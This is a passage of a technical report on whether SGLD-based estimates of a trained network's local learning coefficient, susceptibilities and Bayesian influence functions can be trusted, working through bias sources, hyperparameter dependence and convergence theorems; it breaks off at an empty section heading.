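# Can stochastic-gradient sampling estimates of neural network geometry be trusted?

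## How sampling is used to measure a trained network's geometry

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. If a network had only two weights, one could plot its loss as the height of a surface over a plane. Researchers extend this picture to networks with billions of weights and call it the loss landscape, in which each setting of the weights is a location and its loss is the altitude. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, moves the weights downhill in small steps until they are near the bottom of a valley. It computes the slope at each step from a small random set of examples, called a minibatch.

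The shape of that valley provides information that the loss alone does not. Two networks can have equal losses even though the weights of one can change in far more ways without raising its loss. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks compute their answers, have begun to measure this shape. They use singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models where many parameter settings give the same function. Its central quantities involve volumes in spaces of millions or billions of dimensions, and nobody can compute those directly for a realistic network. Researchers instead estimate them by sampling. They start from the trained weights, run a noisy form of gradient descent called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), and average measurements from the nearby points it visits.

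### Degenerate minima

At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, so the natural first description is curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, and near the trained weights w*

L(w) − L(w*) ≈ ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*).

If every eigenvalue of H is positive, the valley is a bowl and H gives its width in each direction. At a degenerate minimum some eigenvalues are zero.

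*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a small example, the loss K(u,v) = (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the points where the loss is zero form a line, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0. Real networks contain many such trade-offs. With the common ReLU activation, for instance, doubling the weights and bias leading into a unit and halving the weights leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

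A zero eigenvalue of the Hessian does not determine how the loss behaves beyond second order. The functions u² and u² + v⁴ have identical Hessians at the origin, but the first is flat along v while the second rises in every direction. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue ignore degenerate directions, while its rank counts them but does not distinguish a quartic direction from a flat one.

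Measured spectra suggest that this matters in practice. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, describes trained models as persistently having a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero and a few isolated outliers. The eigenvalues near zero may not be exactly zero, and 32-bit arithmetic resolves only about one part in ten million. *HessFormer* (2025), a study of Hessians in very large models, leaves open whether these Hessians are truly low-rank or just have very many nearly flat directions.

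### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory replaces curvature with a question about volume. Suppose one accepts any weights whose loss is within a tolerance δ of the minimum. How fast does the acceptable region shrink as δ goes to zero? Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned Watanabe's answer into a definition for a single trained network. Take a ball around w* in which no point has a lower loss and no equally good point is more degenerate. Let V(δ) be the volume of the part of the ball where L(w) − L(w*) < δ. Then, as δ → 0,

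V(δ) ≈ c · δ^λ · (log 1/δ)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is the multiplicity. In the simplest cases, m is 1 and the logarithm drops out.

For one weight with loss w², the acceptable interval has length 2√δ, so λ = 1/2. With d independent quadratic directions, the region is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to δ^(d/2), so λ = d/2. This is the regular case of classical statistics, in which the LLC is half the parameter count. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) approximates the volume in this case as |det H|^(−1/2) · δ^(d/2), where H is the Hessian. This approximation fails if H has even one zero eigenvalue, because det H is then zero and the expression is infinite.

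For K = (u + v)², the acceptable region is a strip around the line u = −v whose width is proportional to √δ. The strip's length inside the ball hardly changes as δ shrinks, so its area is roughly proportional to δ^(1/2), and λ = 1/2 even though there are two parameters. Making the tolerance δ a hundred times smaller reduces the strip's area by a factor of ten, whereas it would reduce the acceptable area for the round bowl K = u² + v² by a factor of a hundred.

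| Loss near the minimum | Hessian eigenvalues | d/2 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 4, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| u²v⁴ | 0, 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The last two rows have the same Hessian but different LLCs. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, as in the first and third rows, each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and each unused direction adds nothing. This is why people describe λ as an effective count of parameters.

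Hoogland and colleagues warn against reading λ as a measure of how broad the valley is, because for a loss au² + bv², λ equals 1 for all positive a and b. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth, invertible change of variables that preserves the loss does not change λ. Both results depend on the limit δ → 0, and at any tolerance reachable in practice, curvature still affects the volume.

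### A distribution whose average contains λ

Counting volume in a million dimensions is hopeless, but an average can deliver the same exponent. Write K(w) for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*), and draw weights at random with probability density proportional to exp(−τK(w)), where τ is a large number that penalizes high loss. If V(δ) is proportional to δ^λ, then the amount of parameter space with excess loss close to δ is proportional to δ^(λ−1). The excess loss of a random draw therefore has a density proportional to

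δ^(λ−1) · exp(−τδ).

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/τ, so multiplying the average excess loss by τ gives λ. Ji and colleagues compare this to scattering marbles around the valley floor and noting the height at which each one stops. The average height is greater when the valley is steep in more directions.

Two changes make this usable. The true loss L is an average over all data that could occur, which nobody has, so the loss L_n on n available examples stands in for it. And the draws have to stay near w*, because a large network has many other valleys. Lau and colleagues handle the second problem with a quadratic pull toward the trained weights, which gives the localized tempered posterior:

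p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

When the loss is a negative log-likelihood and β = 1, the first term is the one Bayes' rule gives for n observations. A smaller β flattens ("tempers") the distribution, as if there were fewer data. The product nβ, the inverse temperature, corresponds to τ above. The standard choice is β = 1/log n, so that nβ = n/log n, or about 72,000 for a million examples. Because that value forces the sampler to take very small steps, Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m instead, where m is now the minibatch size. For their language models m was 100, which makes nβ about 22. The localization strength γ sets how far draws may spread in directions where the loss doesn't change. If γ alone constrained the draws, each weight would vary around its trained value with variance 1/γ.

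### The SGLD update

Drawing from this distribution is a job for a Markov chain, a sequence of weight settings in which each is a random modification of the last. SGLD comes from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. Applied to the localized tempered posterior, one update is

w_{t+1} = w_t − (ε/2) · [ (nβ/m) · Σ_{i in B_t} ∇ℓ_i(w_t) + γ(w_t − w*) ] + √ε · η_t.

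Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and B_t is the minibatch of m examples for step t. The sum divided by m estimates the gradient of L_n, and the factor nβ scales it to the weight that the loss has in the target. The term γ(w_t − w*) is the gradient of the quadratic pull, which moves the weights back toward where they started. The minus sign makes the step go downhill. The last term adds noise through η_t, a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, one per weight, drawn anew at each step. The drift is proportional to the step size ε, and the noise is proportional to √ε. The noise keeps the chain from settling at a minimum, while the drift keeps it from diffusing away without limit.

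The proportion between drift and noise comes from Langevin dynamics, a continuous-time process from physics whose long-run distribution is exactly the target. Older discrete versions computed the gradient over the whole dataset at every step, and could correct the error from finite steps with an accept-or-reject test. Welling and Teh used minibatches and dropped the test. Their justification required the step size ε to shrink to zero, slowly enough that the steps sum to infinity but fast enough that their squares have a finite sum. Minibatch error is multiplied by ε/2 in the update, so its variance falls as ε², while the variance of the deliberate noise falls only as ε. As ε approaches zero, the deliberate noise therefore dominates the minibatch error, and the discretization error vanishes. Estimates of network geometry keep ε fixed, so this justification does not apply to them.

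### One estimation run

Lau and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. Several of these experiments used ε = 2×10⁻⁷, γ = 1, minibatches of 2,048 images and chains of 3,000 steps.

The chain begins at w* itself. At every step the program computes the loss and its gradient on a minibatch, stores the loss, and applies the update. Storing the loss costs nothing extra, because the gradient computation produces it anyway. For a while the stored losses climb: the chain started at the bottom, and the noise has to push it up to the height where the gradient balances it. Losses from this climb, the burn-in, would pull the average down, so the program discards them. In these experiments it discarded the first 90% and kept the last 300 values. It then averages those, subtracts the loss at the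 starting point, and multiplies by nβ:

LLC estimate = nβ · [ average sampled loss − L_n(w*) ].

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nβ is about 4,600 at the standard setting. If the average sampled loss exceeded the starting loss by 0.1, the estimate would be about 460. An error of 0.001 in the average loss would change the estimate by about 4.6.

Researchers often run several chains from the same w* and pool them. For small transformers trained on regression problems, Hoogland and colleagues used 10 chains of 5,000 steps and dropped the first 1,000 of each. Their paper and one by Lau and colleagues report similar failures. The loss diverges if the steps are too large, and if they are too small, it is still rising when the run ends, so the estimate comes out low. When γ is too weak, the chain can move into a region with lower loss than w*, which may give a negative estimate. When γ is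 too strong, the pull toward w* overwhelms the effect of the loss.

In their first demonstration, Welling and Teh used a million updates (10,000 passes over 100 data points, one point at a time) to sample a distribution over two parameters, whereas the ResNet18 chains made 3,000 updates for 11 million parameters. The tasks differ, since a local estimate needs only the neighbourhood of one minimum and one summary of it, but the original method does not guarantee that a few thousand steps are enough.

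### From averages to covariances

The LLC is one number for a whole network. Two further quantities connect the geometry with particular training data or parts of the network. They are computed from the same kind of draws as the LLC, with a covariance in place of the average.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities to language-model interpretability. Suppose the data distribution q shifts slightly toward another distribution q′, say from general text toward computer code, so that the mixture is (1 − h)q + hq′ for a small h. Choose an observable φ, any quantity that depends on the weights. The susceptibility is the rate at which the posterior average of φ responds:

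χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ΔL).

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains why the derivative can be found without retraining or resampling. If ΔL(w) is the loss of w on q′ minus its loss on q, changing the data multiplies the probability of each draw w by exp(−nβ·h·ΔL(w)), up to normalization. Draws with high ΔL lose weight and the others gain it. The average of φ therefore falls if φ tends to be high where ΔL is high, and doesn't change if the two vary independently. The derivative is defined using the posterior built from the true loss, but the estimator uses the posterior built from the loss on the available examples.

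Baker and colleagues usually define the observable for one component, such as an attention head, which moves information between positions in a text. The observable is the excess loss when only that component's weights depart from their trained values. Replacing q′ with a single token y after a context x gives each token its own score for each head. After subtracting a head's average score, they read a negative value as a sign that the head helps to predict y after x, and a positive value as a sign that it hinders that prediction.

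The Bayesian influence function (BIF) asks what would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The classical influence function answers with a formula that contains the inverse of the Hessian, and at a degenerate minimum there is no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, differentiate a posterior average instead and obtain

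BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓ_i, φ),

where φ is typically the loss on some query example. To estimate it they evaluate the losses on all the training and query examples of interest at every draw, pool the draws from all chains, and compute ordinary sample covariances. They also use a version scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

The output of a run can be laid out as a table with a row for each draw and a column for each loss. The LLC estimate uses the mean of one column, and a BIF uses the covariance of two. Adding a constant to a column therefore makes the LLC estimate wrong but leaves the BIF unchanged. If a chain has the right mean loss but explores too narrow a region, the LLC estimate is right and the BIF is wrong.

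Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organization devoted to singular learning theory, and its collaborators. Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus in the LLC to divide training into stages. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) estimates the LLC for individual attention heads, and Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) relate the LLC to how far a language model can be compressed. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, aiming to reduce its bias toward long and heavily formatted answers.

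### Four gaps between the reported number and the intended one

Let λ_ideal be nβ times the exact average excess loss under the localized tempered posterior, and let λ_chain be the same average under the stationary distribution, the one into which the SGLD chain would settle if it ran forever. For a reported estimate λ_rep,

λ_rep − λ = (λ_ideal − λ) + (λ_chain − λ_ideal) + (λ_rep − λ_chain).

The first bracket is the difference between the ideal finite-temperature quantity and λ. Even a perfect sampler would leave this difference, because λ is defined by a limit and nβ and γ are finite. For K = (u + v)² with nβ = 100, the true λ is 0.5, but Ji and colleagues' formula for quadratic losses gives 0.499 when γ = 1 and 0.400 when γ = 100. Watanabe proved that the ideal estimate is asymptotically unbiased as n grows, but under conditions that the Gaussian pull does not meet. Susceptibilities and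 BIFs have no single limiting value of this kind to be compared with. Kreer and colleagues treat β and γ as part of the definition of what they measure, but concede that no rigorous rule exists for choosing them.

The second bracket is sampler bias. With a fixed step size and minibatch gradients, the chain's stationary distribution, if it has one, differs from the target, so running the chain longer does not remove this bias. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the LLC to reinforcement learning, says the SGLD estimator is likely to be asymptotically biased by an amount that depends on ε, and asks whether that amount can be quantified.

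They do help with the third bracket, finite-run error, which includes leftover burn-in and the random error of averaging correlated draws. How large this error looks depends on how one runs the chains. Hoogland and colleagues reset the random seed at each training checkpoint, so every checkpoint gets the same injected noise and the resulting LLC curve is smoother. The curve is smoother partly because the checkpoints share the error, so its smoothness doesn't show how large the error is.

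The fourth gap, variation over data and training runs, is outside the equation because it concerns λ itself. Retraining the network from another random start, or on a fresh sample of data, changes w* and with it the LLC. This variation is not an error in a claim about one particular checkpoint, but it may be the largest of the four uncertainties in a claim about an architecture or a training method. Lau and colleagues repeated each ResNet18 experiment with five seeds, which changed the initial weights, the course of training and the sampling noise together. The spread across such repeats therefore mixes the third and fourth gaps, and it doesn't show any bias that all five runs share.

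## What the estimate measures when sampling is perfect

If a sampler could draw from the localized tempered posterior exactly, with no burn-in, no finite steps and no limit on the number of draws, the LLC estimate would equal λ_ideal. This value still depends on nβ, γ and the starting point w*. It can differ from λ by a factor of fifty and, unlike λ, it can be negative.

### Watanabe's theorem

The case for the estimator rests on a theorem that Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, proved for a whole parameter space rather than one neighbourhood. Let w₀ be a setting that minimizes the true loss, and let β = β₀/log n for some constant β₀, with natural logarithms throughout. The average of the loss under the tempered posterior is then

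⟨nL_n(w)⟩ = nL_n(w₀) + λ(log n)/β₀ + U_n · √(λ(log n)/(2β₀)) + O_p(1).

U_n is a random quantity with mean zero that depends on which n examples happen to be in the dataset, and O_p(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded in probability as n grows. Subtracting nL_n(w₀) and multiplying by β turns the left side into the estimator:

estimate = λ + U_n · √(λβ₀/(2 log n)) + O_p(1/log n).

The middle term averages to zero over datasets. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (Imai, 2019) reports that the remainder has a bounded expectation before it is multiplied by β, so the bias shrinks like 1/log n. The estimator is therefore asymptotically unbiased, but the bias shrinks very slowly. Going from ten thousand examples to a hundred million only halves 1/log n, from 0.11 to 0.05, and the theorem doesn't bound the constant that multiplies it.

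Even a perfect sampler would give different estimates on different datasets, because U_n varies between them. Watanabe shows that the variance of U_n is below 1 if the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly. In that case, for λ = 100, β₀ = 1 and a million examples, the middle term has a standard deviation below 1.9.

We can work out part of the bias from Watanabe's proof. To leading order, the posterior's normalizing constant is proportional to (log nβ)^(m−1)/(nβ)^λ, where m is the multiplicity. Differentiating its logarithm gives an average estimate of λ − (m − 1)/log(nβ). For the loss u²v², λ is 1/2 and m is 2, so at nβ = 1,000 this formula gives 0.36.

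### Which conditions fail in practice

The theorem assumes that:

- the examples are independent draws from one distribution;
- the parameters lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set with w₀ in its interior, and the prior on that set is suitably smooth;
- the log-likelihood is analytic in the parameters, meaning that a Taylor series reproduces it near every point;
- all minimizers of the true loss make the same predictions, and the log-likelihood ratio f between the best predictions and those of w satisfies E[f] ≥ c·E[f²] for some c > 0;
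- β shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, so that nβ grows without limit.

ReLU networks break the analyticity condition because ReLU has a kink at zero. The inequality on f holds automatically when the model can reproduce the data distribution, as in many synthetic tests, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the inequality is for real data. They also note that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that one can relax most of them case by case.

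Compactness is a more serious problem. The Gaussian pull toward w* gives even distant points in parameter space some probability, and Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that this puts their experiments outside the theorem. Lau and colleagues state that an expansion like Watanabe's holds with the pull included, for some coefficient λ̃. They conjecture that λ̃ equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but leave those conditions to future work.

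The loss u²v⁴ shows that some such conditions are necessary. Near the point (0, 1) it behaves like u², so the LLC there is 1/2. But the loss is also zero everywhere on the line v = 0, where it is flatter and the LLC is 1/4. A Gaussian centred at (0, 1) puts some probability near that line. If γ stays fixed while nβ goes to infinity, the flatter region eventually holds nearly all the probability, and a perfect sampler returns 1/4. The nβ at which this happens grows exponentially with γ. The theorem requires nβ to go to infinity, but a soft boundary like this Gaussian works only while nβ is not too large.

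The last condition also fails in some of the language-model work. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ from the minibatch size, at about 22, so it does not grow with the dataset. More data then brings the estimate closer to a finite-temperature value rather than to λ.

Finally, w₀ minimizes the true loss, which nobody can compute, so researchers use the trained weights instead. Watanabe warns against replacing nL_n(w₀) with the loss at the fitted minimum. In a regular model that can reproduce the data distribution, the two differ by d/2 on average, which changes the estimate by about 7% of λ at a million examples. Watanabe says the difference is much larger than d/2 in singular models. Lau and colleagues make the replacement anyway and report no harm from it in deep linear networks. Trained weights are also often not at a minimum of any loss, a separate problem discussed below.

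### The quadratic case

One can calculate exactly what a perfect sampler returns when the loss near w* is quadratic. Choose coordinates along the eigenvectors of the Hessian, so that the excess loss is ½ Σ μ_i u_i², where μ_i is the curvature in direction i. The target density is then proportional to

exp( −½ Σ (nβμ_i + γ) u_i² ).

Each u_i is an independent Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/(nβμ_i + γ), and its average contribution to the excess loss is ½μ_i times that variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up gives

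estimate = ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ).

If μ_i is far above γ/nβ, the fraction is close to 1 and the direction adds about one half to the estimate. If μ_i equals γ/nβ, the direction adds a quarter, and if μ_i is far below, it adds almost nothing. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the directions with μ_i above γ/nβ. Ji and colleagues use the same formula and identify the sum with the effective number of well-determined parameters, which David MacKay defined in 1992. They also measured the curvatures of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, so the formula can be evaluated for that model.

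The true λ for this loss is half the rank, meaning half the number of directions with any positive curvature at all. Consider a network with 11,100 such directions in three groups, sampled at nβ = 1,000:

| Curvature μ | Directions | Contribution to λ | Contribution at γ = 100 | Contribution at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 500 | 45.5 | 454.5 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 454.5 |
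| Total | 11,100 | 5,550 | 96 | 959 |

Changing γ from 100 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.1 to 0.001 and multiplies the estimate by ten. Neither estimate is close to 5,550, and neither contains sampling error, so longer chains or smaller steps wouldn't help. At γ = 1, getting within 1% of λ requires nβ of about a million, or 17 million examples at the standard temperature.

If every curvature is far below γ/(nβ), the formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the sum of the curvatures. The estimate is then a rescaled Hessian trace, which is one of the measures the LLC was supposed to improve on.

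*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes choosing γ so that small changes to it do not affect the estimate. This works if the curvatures have a wide gap and γ/nβ falls well inside it. In the example above, the threshold γ/nβ is 0.001 at γ = 1, and the nearest groups have curvatures ten times larger and ten times smaller. With 10,000 directions below the threshold, that gap is too narrow, and doubling γ to 2 lowers the estimate from 959 to 705. A plateau in the estimate shows that few directions have curvatures near the threshold, but there may still be thousands of flatter ones below it.

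*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimates the LLC at several temperatures, regresses the results on 1/log(nβ), and takes the intercept as a bias-reduced value. This form is right for the multiplicity bias, (m − 1)/log(nβ), but in the quadratic case the missing part of the estimate has a different form, a sum of terms γ/(nβμ_i + γ). With γ = 1, the three-group example gives 349 at nβ = 100, 959 at 1,000 and 3,045 at 10,000. A line through the first two points has an intercept of about 2,200, and a line through the last two, about 9,300. The true value of 5,550 lies between these intercepts, but the fits don't show where.

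### Starting away from the minimum

λ can't be negative, because the volume of acceptable weights doesn't grow as the tolerance shrinks. Negative estimates nevertheless occur, and sampling error is not needed to produce them.

Take one weight u with loss L(u) = ½(u − b)², and suppose training stopped at u = 0 instead of at the minimum u = b. The pull is centred at 0, so the target is proportional to exp(−½nβ(u − b)² − ½γu²). This is a Gaussian with mean nβb/(nβ + γ) and variance 1/(nβ + γ). Its average loss is

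½ · [ 1/(nβ + γ) + γ²b²/(nβ + γ)² ].

Subtracting the starting loss ½b² and multiplying by nβ gives

estimate = ½ · nβ/(nβ + γ) − ½ · nβ · b² · [ 1 − γ²/(nβ + γ)² ].

The first term is the quadratic formula again. The second lowers the estimate when the starting loss is above the minimum. When γ is small, it lowers the estimate by nearly nβ times the difference between the two losses. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and b = 0.1, the starting loss is only 0.005 above the minimum, but the estimate is −4.5. For the same nβ and γ, the estimate is negative whenever |b| is above about 0.032.

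Lau and colleagues mention a larger γ as one remedy. In this example, raising γ to 100,000 changes the estimate from −4.5 to −0.09, but no value of γ makes it positive. In a large network, the penalty may go unnoticed. If the other directions contribute 100, an excess of 0.005 in the starting loss lowers the estimate to about 95. In their ResNet18 experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and divergent chains by hand. They describe such cases as rare, but this doesn't remove estimates that are too low but still positive.

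The same problem appears without SGLD in *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026). Barajas-Solano trained a network with 20,601 parameters to satisfy a heat equation and sampled around it with the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses full gradients rather than minibatches. The loss there is the squared equation error divided by 2σ², so reducing σ has the same effect as raising nβ. The estimate was about 9.5 at σ = 1 and only slightly larger at σ = 0.1, although the loss was weighted 100 times as heavily. That suggests few directions have curvatures between the thresholds set by those two values of σ. At σ = 0.01, which would have registered the flattest directions, the estimates were often negative, and Barajas-Solano rejected that setting.

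Watanabe's paper contains a way around the starting loss. A corollary of the theorem estimates λ from the average losses at two temperatures:

λ ≈ (⟨L_n⟩₁ − ⟨L_n⟩₂) / (1/(nβ₁) − 1/(nβ₂)).

This estimator doesn't use the loss at the starting point. For the one-weight example, with nβ = 1,000 and nβ = 2,000 and γ = 1, it gives 0.499, while the usual estimator gives −4.5. It requires two accurate averages because it divides one small difference by another, and it still depends on γ.

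Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss. They measure how far the predictions of the perturbed network diverge from those of the trained network, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero at w* and never negative, so w* is an exact minimum. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the same divergence, without the localizing pull, to study networks far from any minimum. The resulting number describes how many ways the weights can change without changing the predictions. When training is unfinished, this differs from how many ways they can change without raising the loss.

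### Whether λ is the right target

So far, this report has treated the difference between λ_ideal and λ as error. Some researchers argue that λ_ideal, the finite-temperature value, is more useful than λ.

The loss u⁴ + 0.001u² illustrates their argument. Its second derivative at zero is positive, so λ = 1/2. But the quadratic term only matters very close to zero, so when nβ is well below a million, a perfect estimate would be near 1/4, the value for u⁴ alone. Removing the quadratic term would halve λ but hardly affect the behavior of a network trained on realistic data. Unlike λ, the finite-temperature value isn't sensitive to features of the loss that are too small to matter.

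Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, works through the argument for a small network whose task is to output zero. The network has one input, 128 tanh hidden units and no biases, for a total of 256 parameters. Its loss is the sum of the squared coefficients of a series of increasingly wiggly polynomials, and these coefficients shrink very fast along the series. With n examples, any coefficient whose square is well below 1/n has no visible effect. The number of visible coefficients grows only like (log n)², which limits the estimate. Vaintrob's sampling experiment agreed with quadratic growth in log n, though Vaintrob concedes that sampling at low temperatures is finicky and that the measurement may be flawed.

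The post put the true λ at 64 and concluded that the estimate would reach it only at astronomically large n. But 64 was too high. A commenter objected below the post that λ must be much lower, and Vaintrob agreed, adding that Watanabe had pointed out the same thing by email. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (2026) gives an asymptotic bound that comes to ½√(2H) for one input, one output and H hidden units, or about 8 for this network. The value is so low because shrinking all the input weights together suppresses the higher polynomials at once.

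The correction weakens the example considerably, though Vaintrob maintains that the fundamental issue remains. If the estimate grows like (log n)², reaching 8 instead of 64 divides the required log n by about 2.8, so a requirement of 10²⁴ examples, for instance, would fall to roughly 3×10⁸. For wide networks of this type, the required n still grows faster than any power of the width. The commenter also noted that λ doesn't grow with the width in a two-layer linear network, and Vaintrob accepted that λ is much lower there. The size of the gap therefore depends on the architecture, but the general point still holds. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the theory is exact for any fixed network once n is large enough, but argues that below that n the errors can be very large in high dimensions.

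On this view, nβ sets the estimate's resolution. Chen and Murfet interpret it similarly in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). As β increases, the estimate begins to include what the model has learned about rarer and rarer pairs of adjacent tokens. *memorization generalization in practice* argues for sweeping the whole range of temperatures instead of reporting one. The three-group example supports this, since we learn far more about the curvatures from 349, 959 and 3,045 together than from any one of them.

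The reply is convincing about temperature, but it doesn't justify any particular γ. If nβ follows from the size of the dataset, the estimate describes what that much data can distinguish. γ has no such interpretation, because researchers add it to keep the sampler nearby. In the quadratic case the estimate depends only on the ratio nβ/γ, so choosing γ freely undoes whatever meaning the choice of nβ had.

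### What has to accompany the number

λ is the same in any smooth coordinates, and λ_ideal isn't. Suppose that one expresses every weight in units ten times as large. All the curvatures become a hundred times greater, and with γ still at 100 the estimate in the three-group example rises from 96 to 959 for the same network.

The same thing can happen to two networks in identical units. Consider a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with loss ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, and λ is 1/2 at both. The curvature is a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. With nβ = γ = 100, the quadratic formula gives estimates of 0.33 and 0.50. This affects comparisons that hold all the sampler settings fixed. Lau and colleagues found lower estimates in networks trained with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large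 weights. Weight decay changes the size of the weights, so some of that difference could come from the coordinates rather than from λ.

Ji and colleagues measure each weight in units of the typical magnitude in its weight matrix, so that γ limits proportional changes. This is reasonable, but their estimates are not comparable with estimates in raw coordinates at the same γ.

A reported estimate thus needs to come with nβ, γ, the parameter coordinates, the loss function and some evidence that w* is close to a minimum, because without them 96 and 959 are both correct answers for the same network. Reporting n alone is not enough, since papers derive nβ from it in different ways. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) meets part of this requirement by defining an "estimated" LLC with n, β and γ as explicit hyperparameters. When all of these are stated, λ_ideal is a definite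 property of a network, and another group could try to reproduce it.

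## Which convergence theorems cover neural networks

The definition of sampler bias as the gap between λ_chain and λ_ideal assumes that the SGLD chain has a stationary distribution. Several families of theorems guarantee this, or guarantee that averages over the chain approach averages under the target distribution, if the loss meets certain conditions across all of parameter space. Deep networks generally violate these conditions. Some violations occur too far from the trained weights for any real chain to reach, but others occur where the chain spends most of its time.

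### Why the growth of the gradient matters

Write U(w) for nβL_n(w) + (γ/2)‖w − w*‖², so that the target is proportional to exp(−U). If the gradient of U is exact, squaring the update and averaging over the injected noise gives

E‖w_{t+1}‖² = ‖w_t‖² − ε⟨w_t, ∇U(w_t)⟩ + (ε²/4)‖∇U(w_t)‖² + εd,

where d is the number of weights and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. The inner product measures how strongly the drift pulls the chain back toward the origin. The squared gradient measures overshoot, which happens when a finite step carries the chain past the centre and out the other side. Minibatch noise adds its variance to the overshoot.

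A chain can settle down only if the pull exceeds the overshoot at large distances. If the gradient grows in proportion to ‖w‖, both grow as ‖w‖², but the overshoot carries an extra factor of ε, so the pull exceeds it when ε is small enough. If the gradient grows as ‖w‖³, the pull grows as ‖w‖⁴ and the overshoot as ‖w‖⁶, so the overshoot is larger far enough out, however small ε is. The standard theorems therefore limit the gradient to linear growth in one form or another.

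### Step sizes that shrink to zero

Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, turned Welling and Teh's informal argument into a theorem. The theorem requires step sizes that fall to zero but whose sum goes to infinity. It also requires a Lyapunov function V(w) that goes to infinity as |w| does, and that the drift reduces wherever V is large. V must have bounded second derivatives, and both the squared gradient of U and the variance of the minibatch error must be at most a constant times V. V therefore grows at most quadratically, so the gradient of U can grow at most linearly.

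Under these conditions, an average of the samples weighted by step size converges to the target average with probability one. With some further conditions, Teh and colleagues also prove a central limit theorem. If the step sizes ε_k add up to T, the random error is of order T^(−1/2) and the bias is of order Σε_k²/T. For step sizes that fall as k^(−a), with a below 1/2, the random error after m steps is of order m^(−(1−a)/2) and the bias is of order m^(−a). These rates are equal at a = 1/3, where the root mean squared error falls as m^(−1/3). Reducing that error tenfold then takes a thousand times as many steps, compared with a hundred times as many samples for ordinary Monte Carlo. The paper's abstract gives m^(−1/3) as the rate for the mean squared error, which actually falls as m^(−2/3).

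Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, obtained the same m^(−2/3) rate with a fixed step size ε. They bound the mean squared error after m steps by a constant times ε² + 1/(mε), which is smallest when ε is proportional to m^(−1/3). Shrinking the steps therefore gives no better rate than choosing a fixed step size to suit the length of the run. They also warn that the discrete chain may have no stationary distribution.

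Some small networks meet the conditions for consistency. One example is a classifier with one hidden layer of tanh units, trained with the cross-entropy loss, once the Gaussian pull toward w* is added. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the network's outputs is bounded, and the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights grow at most linearly, so V = 1 + ‖w‖² satisfies the conditions. A second hidden layer violates the growth condition, because the derivative with respect to a first-layer weight contains products of weights from the two later layers. Squared error violates it too, because its derivative grows with the outputs. Teh and colleagues say their analysis typically does not apply to high-dimensional or multimodal targets.

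### Strongly convex targets

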